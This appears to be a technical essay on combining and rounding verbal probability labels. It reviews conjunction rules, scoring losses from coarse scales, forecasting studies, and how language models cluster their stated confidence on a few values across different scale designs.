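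Few people would round this way if they could see the whole list, but it happens more easily when the conclusion of one argument becomes a premise of the next. Suppose a book has five chapters, each resting on two "almost certain" (0.9) findings. Each chapter's conclusion then has probability 0.81, which rounds to "almost certain". A reader who combines only the five chapter labels gets 0.9⁵ = 0.59, or "no clue", but the probability that all ten findings are true is 0.35. The book's author can prevent this error by reporting, for each chapter, the label of its conclusion and how many claims it relies on at each level.

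Expert systems reasoned by chaining if-then rules supplied by specialists. *Selecting Uncertainty Calculi and Granularity* (Bonissone and Decker, 2013), which dates from the 1980s and went online much later, let experts choose among 5, 9 or 13 terms such as "small chance" and "most likely". Each term stood for a range of probabilities. After every operation, the program converted the result back to the nearest term. This kept confidence in words throughout the chain, which is convenient for users, but it meant rounding at every step.

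Another approach is to combine the labels directly, without any probabilities behind them. Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (2013), in *Can Uncertainty Management be Realized in a Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, wanted such a rule for a system that interprets recordings of brain activity, because the medical experts they consulted said that they didn't use numbers. They required, among other things, that the order and grouping of claims make no difference and that a conjunction never rank above any of its parts. They proved that every rule of this kind is built from two simpler ones:

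- The minimum rule gives a conjunction the lower of the two labels.
- The step-down rule numbers the labels from the top, with "certain" as 1, and combines label i with label j to give label i + j − 1. It stops at the lowest label above "certain that not".

A scale of seven labels allows 16 mixtures of the two. The table applies the pure versions to independent claims, each with probability 0.9.

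| "Almost certain" claims | Probability that all are true | Multiply all, then round | Minimum rule, or rounding at each step | Step-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | almost certain | almost certain | quite confident |
| 3 | 0.73 | quite confident | almost certain | no clue |
| 5 | 0.59 | no clue | almost certain | almost certain that not |
| 10 | 0.35 | quite confident that not | almost certain | almost certain that not |

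The minimum rule never lowers the label, and the step-down rule lowers it far too fast. No mixture of the two rules fixes this, because a rule that combines labels two at a time must always give the same result for two "almost certain" claims. If that result is "almost certain", a thousand such claims will also be labelled "almost certain". If it is anything lower, the label is already wrong for two claims at 0.9. Kowalewska's method avoids this problem because it uses the whole list.

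### Claims that depend on each other

Multiplying probabilities assumes that the claims are independent. Without that assumption, the probabilities of the separate claims only set limits on the probability of the conjunction:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If four claims each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is between 0.6 and 0.9. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The probability is 0.9 if the errors always occur together, as with the claims from a single archive. It is 0.6 if no two errors ever occur together, because the four 0.1 chances of error then add up to a 0.4 chance that at least one claim is false.

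If ten claims each have probability 0.9, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so the separate probabilities constrain it very little. It is 0 in a lottery with ten tickets and one winner, where each ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing but they can't all lose.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) proves these bounds for claims about whether an AI agent has completed its task. It notes that when claims overlap, multiplying can count the same doubt several times and make the result too low.

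The lower bound leads to a simpler version of Kowalewska's rules. Adams and Levine define the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and state that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. An "almost certain" claim has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a "quite confident" claim has an uncertainty of 0.3. A conjunction is guaranteed a probability of at least 0.6 if the uncertainties of its claims add up to no more than 0.4. Four "almost certain" claims add up to exactly 0.4, as do one "almost certain" claim and one "quite confident" claim. Addition therefore gives the same two rules as multiplication, without assuming independence.

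Dependence therefore can't make the two rules approve a conjunction with a probability below 0.6, as long as each claim has exactly the probability its level stands for. It can still make the rules too cautious, since they reject five "almost certain" claims even when the claims must be all true or all false. The guarantee is weaker when claims are less probable than their level's value. "Almost certain" also covers 0.81, and four claims at 0.81 could have a joint probability of only 0.24. Addition and multiplication also give increasingly different results for longer lists. Seven claims at 0.9 have a joint probability of 0.48 if they are independent, but it could be as low as 0.3 if they are not.

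Kowalewska's own remedy is to use conditional levels. The first claim gets its ordinary level. The second gets the level it would have if the first were true, the third gets the level it would have if the first two were true, and so on. The usual rules then apply. This follows the chain rule of probability, which holds however the claims depend on each other:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

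Conditional levels handle the ten-ticket lottery correctly. The first ticket has a 0.9 probability of losing. If it loses, the second has an 8/9 probability of losing, and the probability keeps falling with each further loss. If the first nine tickets lose, the tenth must win, so "the tenth ticket will lose" gets the label "certain that not", and the product, which is the probability that all ten lose, is zero.

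Conditional levels do worse when claims support each other. Suppose a model copies ten figures from one audited report. The first figure is correct with probability 0.9, and each later one is correct with probability 0.99 if the earlier ones are. All ten are then correct with probability 0.9 × 0.99⁹ = 0.82, which counts as "almost certain". But 0.99 rounds to 0.9, because only logical truths count as "certain", so the method gives 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, as if the figures were independent. Conditional levels can't correct for strong positive dependence unless the scale has a level close enough to 1.

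The order of the claims can also affect the result. Suppose a parcel will arrive this week with probability 0.78 and by Wednesday with probability 0.61. If it arrives by Wednesday, it arrives this week, so the conjunction has probability 0.61, which rounds to 0.7, or "quite confident". Starting with the Wednesday claim gives the right answer, 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Starting with the week claim gives 0.7 for the first claim and 0.61 ÷ 0.78 = 0.78 for the second given the first, which also rounds to 0.7. The product is then 0.49, or "no clue", so whether to believe the conjunction depends on which claim comes first. Kowalewska acknowledges this effect and notes that it shrinks as the number of levels grows. King and colleagues warn that order can matter even with numeric probabilities, because estimated conditional probabilities, unlike exact ones, may give different products in different orders.

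Someone also has to judge the conditional levels directly, because labels alone are a poor basis for calculating them. With probabilities, P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Xiang and colleagues tried the equivalent with labels, using all 32 rules that their requirements allow for an eight-label scale. They tested the rules on how likely a fire is after someone sees smoke, hears an alarm, or both. Ordinary probabilities gave 0.48 for smoke, 0.37 for the alarm and 0.98 for both. With 24 of the rules, smoke and alarm together supported a fire no more than either did alone. The other eight gave an answer that spanned at least half the scale. Xiang and colleagues conclude that label systems of this kind may be of little use. Kowalewska's levels have probabilities behind them, so they can avoid this problem, but only if people calculate with those probabilities.

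### When the weakest link is enough

The weakest-link rule applies the minimum rule to a whole list, giving a conjunction the lowest label among its claims. It requires no arithmetic or agreement about what the labels mean in numbers.

The rule comes from a serious theory of uncertainty. Possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, ranks situations by how plausible they are. It measures the certainty of a claim, called its necessity or N, by the most plausible way in which the claim could be false. The less plausible that is, the more certain the claim. A conjunction is false whenever any of its members is false, so its most plausible failure is simply the most plausible failure among its members:

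N(A and B) = min(N(A), N(B))

*An Ordinal View of Independence with Application to Plausible Reasoning* (2013) notes that in possibility theory, anyone who accepts A and accepts B also accepts both together, a property called conjunction closure. But like Spohn's ranking theory, possibility theory does not account for the growing risk that at least one claim in a long list is false.

The minimum of the claims' probabilities is the upper Fréchet bound on the probability of their conjunction. It can be far above the true probability but never below it, so it is safe for rejecting conjunctions. If one claim falls below the threshold for belief, the conjunction does too, regardless of the other claims.

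Bonissone and Decker interpret the minimum as the best case, multiplication as the case of independence and the lower Fréchet bound as the worst case. If 30% of the students at a college are engineers and 80% are men, these rules give 30%, 24% and 10% respectively for the share who are male engineers. Bonissone and Decker compared nine rules ranging from the worst case to the best. On a five-term scale, the nine fell into three groups, each containing one of the three rules above. Rules in the same group gave identical results, so on a scale this short only the choice of group matters.

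Sometimes a conjunction is exactly as probable as its weakest link. Suppose a lamp, a fridge and a router all go off at once. The cause is a power cut in the street with probability 0.9, a tripped fuse in the house with probability 0.09, or separate faults in all three appliances with probability 0.01. "The neighbours have no power" then has probability 0.9, while "the fridge still works" and "the router still works" each have probability 0.99. All three claims are true exactly when there is a power cut, so their conjunction has probability 0.9, the same as the first claim. Adding more consequences of a power cut to the conjunction would not lower its probability.

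This example uses a big-stepped probability. Under the definition in *A Unified framework for order-of-magnitude confidence relations* (2012), each possible situation is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. Here 0.9 exceeds 0.09 + 0.01, and 0.09 exceeds 0.01. When one situation has more than half the probability, as the power cut does, any claim that is more likely than not must be true in that situation, because the other situations together have less than half. The conjunction of all such claims is also true there, so closure holds for them. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) explains that claims with a probability above one half are not closed in general, which is why researchers turned to this class.

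In the preface paradox, by contrast, the most probable situation is that the book contains no errors, but all the other situations together are far more probable. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, all situations are equally probable. The weakest-link rule therefore suits a list of consequences of one dominant explanation, but it gives far too much confidence to a long list of facts that could each be wrong for a different reason.

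## What is lost when a probability is rounded to a label

Rounding a probability to a label does some harm even when nobody will combine the claim with others. The harm is small on average, but it can be large for nearly certain claims and for decisions that depend on a small risk.

### The average cost

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is p, and claims with that credence are true with frequency p. If the model reports m instead, the claim scores (1 − m)² when it is true and m² when it is false. Its expected Brier score is

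p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (m − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the expected score for reporting p itself, so rounding the credence p to a reported value m adds (m − p)². If a label covers a range of width w, credences are spread evenly over that range, and the label stands for its midpoint, rounding adds w²/12 on average.

| Equal labels | Width | Added to the Brier score | Increase over exact credences |
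|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.0093 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0033 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.0017 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The last column assumes credences that spread evenly from 0 to 1, for which exact reports score 0.167. The first few extra labels bring most of the benefit. Going from two labels to five lowers the score by 0.0175, while going from five to twenty lowers it by only another 0.0031.

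Real forecasts aren't spread so evenly. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The exact forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19. Sorting them into very few bins and replacing each forecast with its bin's average made the score up to 25% worse.

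### Claims that are nearly certain

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.999 that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and reports "very likely", which stands for 0.9. Rounding adds (0.999 − 0.9)² = 0.0098 to the expected Brier score, about three times the average increase for five labels. The exact report would have an expected score of 0.001, so the label scores about eleven times worse. It also overstates the chance of error a hundredfold, as 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000.

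Rounding 0.999 to 0.9 adds the same average penalty under the Brier score as rounding 0.599 to 0.5, though hardly anyone would mind the second change. The logarithmic score separates the two cases better. Its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and rounding adds an average of 0.100 in the first case and 0.020 in the second.

That sensitivity has a drawback, because answer keys contain mistakes. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, claims with a true probability of 0.999 will be recorded as true only 98.9% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that with such mistakes, a forecaster who keeps every probability some distance away from 0 and 1 can get a better logarithmic score than one who reports the true probabilities, even if few of the true probabilities are extreme.

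Precise probabilities near certainty take a lot of data to check, even with a perfect answer key. To rule out a 1% error rate at the usual 95% confidence level, we would need to see a model get about 300 independent claims right in a row.

### Putting the boundary where the decision is

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay invoices. Paying a correct invoice without human review saves $1 of staff time, and paying a wrong one costs $99. If the invoice is correct with probability p, automatic payment gains p − 99(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.99. In general, if a right action gains 1 and a wrong one loses λ, acting is worthwhile only if p is above λ/(1 + λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses this threshold to judge when a model should have declined to answer.

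Now take 1,000 invoices. The agent's credence is 0.999 for 800 of them and 0.9 for the other 200, and it is well calibrated. On a five-label scale, all of them are "very likely", which covers 0.8 to 1. The company can then treat them only as one group:

- Paying them all gains $720 on the 800 good bets and loses $1,800 on the other 200, a net loss of $1,080.
- Reviewing them all saves nothing.

If the scale has a boundary at 0.99, the company can pay the 800 and review the 200. It gains $720, the same as it would with numeric probabilities.

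Two labels are enough for a decision with one known threshold, if the boundary between them is at that threshold. Three thresholds require four labels. For example, a research assistant might mention a claim if its probability is above 0.5, rely on it without a second source above 0.9, and act on it without review above 0.99. Its labels should then cover 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, 0.9 to 0.99, and 0.99 to 1. Labels of equal width fit these thresholds poorly. Even with fifty of them, the top label covers 0.98 to 1, so it doesn't show whether a claim is above 0.99.

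This approach works only if the scale's designer knows the thresholds in advance. If the cost of a wrong payment rises to $999, the threshold moves to 0.999, and the top label then covers probabilities on both sides of it. A numeric probability works with any threshold, so it is the better choice when many users with different costs read the same output.

The person deciding often has their own evidence as well. Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, consider a referee who knows roughly how often each player commits fouls, sees an incident imperfectly and must decide whether it was a foul. The referee can remember only a few categories of player, each with one typical foul rate. The foul rate that should tip the decision depends on what the referee saw, so no single cutoff is right for every incident. The boundary between two categories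 should lie at the foul rate where assigning a player to either category gives the same expected loss.

With many categories, the best arrangement makes them narrowest where cases are common and where a wrong probability does the most harm. Doubling the number of categories then cuts the remaining loss to about a quarter, as in the w²/12 formula. In an example where foul rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best three or four categories sit somewhat closer to the middle than equal-width categories would, since a referee's decision is least settled there. Equal widths still do almost as well. When one kind of mistake is four times as harmful as the other, the best categories shift and equal widths lose more.

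Labels can reasonably cover unequal ranges just because some probabilities occur more often than others. Stephenson and colleagues describe a scale that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts used for seasonal temperatures, with boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The forecasts concern three temperature ranges that are equally common in the long run, so a typical probability is about a third, and a single label for everything above 0.7 loses little information if forecasts rarely go that high. The same scale would work poorly for a model that answers easy factual questions and is nearly always right.

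### What rounding cost human forecasters

The best human evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers rounded each forecaster's numeric probability to the midpoint of a label's range and measured how much this worsened the Brier score on each question.

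They tried two, three and seven labels of equal width. They also tried the seven labels of unequal width that the US Director of National Intelligence recommends, which are narrow at the ends ("almost certain" means 95 to 99%) and wider at "likely" and "unlikely". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score.

| Forecasters | 7 unequal labels | 7 equal labels | 3 labels | 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
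| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, whom the project picked each year as its top 2%, lost by far the most. This is partly because their scores were already close to zero, so even a small increase is a large percentage. A well-calibrated forecast of 0.99 becomes 0.93 on a scale of seven equal labels, which alone makes its expected score 38% worse. A few questions also raise the average losses. The superforecasters' median loss with seven equal labels was 10.2%, still far above the 1.2% for all forecasters.

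Superforecasters' losses were largest at the ends of the scale. With seven equally wide labels, rounding made their scores 86% worse on average for forecasts in the top and bottom labels, and 1.8% worse for those in the middle label. This is why narrow end labels helped them so much. Friedman and colleagues note that the unequal scale reduced the average loss but made a majority of forecasts worse, because its "likely" and "unlikely" labels are wider.

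They also estimated that the average superforecaster needed 11.3 equal-width labels before rounding stopped doing detectable harm. An hour of training in probabilistic reasoning increased the number ordinary forecasters needed, while education and numeracy made no clear difference once forecasting skill was taken into account.

The losses in this study come only from rounding numeric forecasts to labels, each standing for an agreed number. Nobody forecast in words, so the losses don't include any effect of confusion about what the words mean.

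### Rounding as a way to show doubt

People also round because an exact number can make a guess seem more precise than it is. Someone who guesses that a new bridge has a 12% chance of opening on time may prefer to say "unlikely", so that nobody thinks they calculated it carefully.

Rounding a probability to a label discards information without telling the listener how shaky the estimate is. A fair coin has a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and someone unfamiliar with two small towns might also assign 0.5 to the claim that one lies north of the other. More research will hardly change the coin estimate, but a glance at a map will move the town estimate to 0 or 1. Philosophers call this a difference in the resilience of a credence. The label "even chance" applies equally to both claims, so it conveys resilience no better than 0.5 does.

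Reporting the estimate and its resilience separately is more informative, such as "12%, but an afternoon's research would probably move that by about 5 points". This takes more words and often isn't worth the trouble. But if the estimate goes into a further calculation, rounding 12% to 10% makes any result proportional to it a sixth too low, and a listener who hears only "unlikely" has to guess a number.

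The extra digits may, however, be noise. If a forecaster's claims at 0.41 come true as often as those at 0.44, the second digit carries no information and may make the forecast look more careful than it was. Defenders of precision reply that extra digits can improve forecasts on average even when their effect is too weak to detect. On that view, 11.3 labels is the most precision that the tournament data could show to be useful, and finer distinctions may still help.

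That reply is sound as long as the small differences make forecasts more accurate, but in the tournament they sometimes didn't. Among all forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts to the midpoint of the top or bottom seventh improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, because the coarser labels corrected some of the forecasters' overconfidence.

### When extra precision helps

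Whether precision helps depends on how outcomes change with stated confidence inside a label. Stephenson and colleagues show that the loss from binning equals twice the covariance between forecasts and outcomes inside the bins, minus the variance of the forecasts there. If V is the variance of stated confidence inside a label, and the share of true claims rises by b for each unit of stated confidence, replacing every number with the label's average adds

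(2b − 1) × V

to the Brier score. For calibrated numbers b is 1, and the loss is V, which is w²/12 when they spread evenly. If the numbers are pure noise, b is 0 and rounding improves the score by V. The two effects cancel at b = ½.

Suppose a model's probability is 0.82 for half of its "very likely" answers and 0.98 for the other half. The table compares these probabilities with a single label that stands for 0.9.

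| Share true at 0.82 | Share true at 0.98 | b | Effect of rounding on the Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.0064 worse |
| 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0032 better |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.0064 better |

The numbers in the middle row contain some information, but they exaggerate the differences between answers. A reader who takes them at face value is better off with the label. A program with enough past outcomes can do better still by replacing 0.82 with 0.88 and 0.98 with 0.92, which it couldn't do if the model had reported only "very likely".

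The same condition applies to AI systems, and asking a model for more digits does not satisfy it. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) reports what happened when language models were asked for confidence to three decimal places in six combinations of model and dataset. In all six, confidence became worse at separating the two classes. For GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions, the measure of separation fell from 0.936 to 0.580, no better than random scores.

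More confidence levels don't guarantee better decisions, even when the levels come from asking extra questions. Sun and colleagues had models answer ten sub-questions about each case and trained a small statistical model to combine the answers. This raised the median number of usable confidence levels from 6 to 228. Yet across 25 combinations of model and dataset, the overall trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer errors improved in 10 and got worse in 12. The extra levels gave finer control over where to set a threshold but didn't reliably improve the selection of cases above it.

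A model sometimes has finer information than its stated confidence conveys. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested a 2-billion-parameter model on 10,705 questions, and it answered about 81% correctly. Its stated confidence, which took only a handful of values, had an ECE of 0.07 but an AUROC of 0.57. No confidence threshold could select a set of answers that was at least 90% correct. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.88 and could select 62% of the answers at 95% accuracy. On datasets the classifier had not been trained on, that share fell to 21%.

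A finer scale would not have helped this model without a better source of confidence, because its stated numbers barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The classifier's scores did separate them, and rounding those scores to five labels could have removed the differences needed to apply a 95% threshold.

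## How language models use the scale they are given

When a prompt allows any whole number from 0 to 100, language models write the same few numbers repeatedly. Even if a model uses only five or six numbers, replacing the scale with five labels can lose information, depending on which numbers the model uses and whether the labels distinguish them.

### A few favourite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three datasets: 1,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In each prompt, they asked for an answer and a whole number for confidence. They defined only the ends of the scale, with the lowest number meaning no confidence and the highest meaning absolute certainty.

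| Model | Commonest value | Share of reports | Accuracy at that value | Share of top three values | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 90% | 15 |

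The clustered scores are also overconfident. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100, which the prompt defined as absolute certainty, it was wrong about one time in five.

Entropy measures how varied the reports are. Five labels can carry at most 2.32 bits and 101 values at most 6.66, in each case when a model uses them all equally often. Dai and Wang give entropies between 0.95 bits for Gemini and 1.88 for Llama 4 Maverick, all below the five-label maximum, but these figures are too low to fit the shares in the table. Gemini's shares alone imply at least about 1.4 bits. The shares and the number of distinct values imply an entropy below 2.32 bits for Gemini and the two Qwen models, but for the other three it could be above or below that.

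Low entropy is acceptable as long as the values a model uses distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that wrote 100 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one would separate them perfectly with only two values, while random numbers would have high entropy and reveal nothing about which answers are right.

### Separating good confidence from easy questions

AUROC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, but it also depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a judge must decide whether each sentence came from speech or writing. Each sentence seems more speech-like or more writing-like to the judge, and the impressions from the two sources form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d'. When d' is large, the judge makes few mistakes and can also easily tell which judgements are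 doubtful, because those impressions fall near the border between speech-like and writing-like.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d', the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that someone actually gave. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives an efficiency ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the judgements, and a lower ratio means that they reflect only some of it.

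*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied the method to three models that rated their confidence from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.87 when it judged whether film reviews were positive, but 0.73 when it separated speech from writing. Its efficiency ratio was almost the same on both tasks, at 0.86 and 0.87. Its confidence ratings therefore seem to have been equally good on both, and the AUROC seems to have been lower on the second task because that task was harder.

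Dai and Wang use a simpler calculation. They count each report as high or low confidence, depending on whether it exceeds a cut-off, and then compute

meta-d' = z(share of right answers with high confidence) − z(share of wrong answers with high confidence)

where z converts a share into standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, use the same formula under the name "type-2 d'".

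The efficiency ratio is harder to interpret in this version. The full method calculates d' from a choice between two alternatives, independently of the confidence ratings. Mathematics problems and four-option questions don't involve such a choice, so Dai and Wang calculate both d' and meta-d' from confidence and correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, warns that this keeps the ratio near 1 whatever the quality of the confidence, and dropped the ratio from that study for this reason. The ratio can also be unstable. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), storing a model's weights at a different numerical precision changed how four subjects ranked by efficiency ratio, but not how they ranked by AUROC. The meta-d' column below therefore deserves more weight than the ratio.

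### Twenty-one values did best

Dai and Wang repeated their questions with scales of five different sizes and converted every confidence report to a value between 0 and 1. The averages for meta-d' and the ratio include a seventh model, Llama 3 8B.

| Scale | Possible values | Meta-d' | Efficiency ratio | ECE (six models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 11 | 1.45 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
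| 0 to 20 | 21 | 1.59 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 50 | 51 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

The 0-to-20 scale had the highest meta-d' for every model, and the 0-to-5 scale had the lowest. Accuracy on the questions changed by less than one percentage point. The 0-to-20 scale kept its advantage for GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick when Dai and Wang made the models' output more random. It also kept its advantage for GPT-5.2 when they reversed the meaning of the two ends.

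GPT-5.2 chose multiples of five for 94% of its reports on the 0 to 100 scale. A scale from 0 to 20 has as many values as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it could express nearly every distinction the model was already making. This explains why removing 80 values did no harm, but not why the models improved. Dai and Wang suggest that the 0 to 20 scale offers fewer of the round numbers that are common in training text. GPT-5.2's share of multiples of five did fall to 61% on the knowledge questions, but part of that drop comes from converting between the scales, since 90 and 95 become 18 and 19, which aren't multiples of five.

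A scale from 0 to 5 has steps of 20 percentage points, so a model that would have written 90%, 95% or 100% has to write 4 or 5.

### The cut-off and the six-value scale

The measurement may have produced part of the poor result for the 0 to 5 scale, which would weaken it as evidence against five-point labels. Dai and Wang used cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95 and counted only reports strictly above the cut-off as high confidence. They report one set of results in their tables without specifying which cut-off they used.

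| Scale | High confidence at a cut-off of 0.9 | High confidence at a cut-off of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 to 20 | 19 and 20 | 20 |
| 0 to 50 | 46 to 50 | 48 to 50 |
| 0 to 100 | 91 to 100 | 96 to 100 |

On the 0-to-5 scale, a 4 therefore counts the same as a 0. Suppose a model gives a 5 to 60% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a 4 to another 35% of its right answers and another 20% of its wrong ones. If only a 5 counts as high, meta-d' is z(0.60) − z(0.40), or 0.51. If a 4 also counts, meta-d' is z(0.95) − z(0.60), or 1.39. The ratings are the same in both cases. They distinguish right answers from wrong ones mostly through the difference between a 4 and anything lower, which both of Dai and Wang's cut-offs ignore.

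The choice of cut-off would make no difference if confidence in right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width. Cacioli's study of four small models, which measured confidence by token probability, found that the ratio of the two widths varied from 0.78 to 1.18. An unsuitable cut-off can raise the score as well as lower it, so the published tables don't show how much of the gap in scores between the 0 to 5 and 0 to 20 scales is real. Calculating the scores from every boundary on each scale would show this.

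The 0-to-5 scale does much better when measured by ECE, which doesn't need a cut-off. For each of the six models, its ECE was 0.01 to 0.02 higher than that of the 0-to-100 scale. This difference is small, especially since the calculation treats a 4 as a probability of 0.8, which the prompt never told the model. The 0-to-20 scale still did best, but much of its lead depends on how the bins are drawn. With bins of equal width, its ECE on the knowledge questions was lower than that of the 0-to-100 scale by 0.028 for GPT-5.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, both differences shrank to 0.003.

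Comparing the scales by AUROC would be most useful, but Dai and Wang report it only for the 0 to 100 scale, and one of those figures conflicts with their other results. Gemini gave a confidence of 100 to 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right, compared with 78% of all its answers. About 65% of its wrong answers must therefore have received a 100. Right answers can at best tie with these, so Gemini's AUROC can't be much above 0.6, yet the reported value is 0.79. Given errors like this in the tables, small differences between scales are weak evidence that one works better than another.

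On a real five-point scale, Servajean and Servajean's method, which uses all the boundaries between ratings, gave efficiency ratios from 0.65 to 0.90 across three models and three tasks. Five points were therefore enough to convey much of the available information, although the study tested no finer scale for comparison. But a good ratio doesn't guarantee useful ratings. When Mistral-Medium-2508 had to detect whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence, its ratio was 0.69 but its AUROC was only 0.55. The task was hard, so there was little information to convey, and many right and wrong answers had the same rating.

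A scale's range can matter even when its number of steps doesn't. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and twelve people grade the same texts, with fractions allowed. The models agreed with the people most on a 0 to 5 scale and least on a 0 to 10 scale. Grading a text isn't the same as stating confidence in an answer, but the result is a reason not to treat 0 to 20 as the best scale for every purpose.

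### Raised floors and odd ranges

Dai and Wang found little sign that models adjust their reports to use the whole scale when its lower end is raised. A model that did so would change a report of 90 on a scale from 0 to 100 to 96 on a scale from 60 to 100. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference, but starting it at 60 reduced the efficiency ratio for every model, from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.62 to 0.43 for Qwen3-30B. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's reports covered only 3% of the range.

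The cut-off affects this test too. On a scale from 60 to 100, a report has to be at least 97 to exceed a cut-off of 0.9. If a model keeps reporting 95 regardless of the scale, its report counts as high confidence on the ordinary scale and low confidence on the new one. This difference in classification may partly explain the lower ratios, but the narrow spread of reports doesn't depend on any cut-off.

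Dai and Wang also tried ranges with unusual endpoints, such as 0 to 73, 14 to 86 and 3 to 38. About a fifth of the whole numbers in these ranges are multiples of five, but on the three ranges about 72 points wide, 69 to 83% of the models' reports were multiples of five. On the 3 to 38 range, 58 to 68% were, and 9 to 21% of reports fell well outside the range. Even changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 slightly lowered the efficiency ratio for every model.

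These results make it hard to interpret a number like 95 as a measurement on the scale in the prompt. The number seems to come partly from the model's tendency to write certain numbers after the word "confidence". Giving the model an unfamiliar range doesn't remove this tendency and introduces new errors.

### Ties can reverse a ranking

When a model's confidence reports cluster on a few values, a user has few thresholds to choose from. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 film-review sentences as positive or negative. The model used eight confidence values, and more than half of its reports were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the answers left a set that was 97.9% correct. To reach 98%, a user had to use the next available threshold,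 which rejected 39.7% of the answers.

Ties also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often plot accuracy against the share of answers rejected and measure the area under the curve. When ties leave only a few thresholds, the area depends on how they connect the points. Drawing straight lines assumes that accuracy rises steadily between thresholds, while a step curve counts an improvement only from the threshold that achieves it. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways for Qwen3-32B on four classification datasets.

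| Source of confidence | Area, straight lines | Area, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, after two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.723 | 0.723 |

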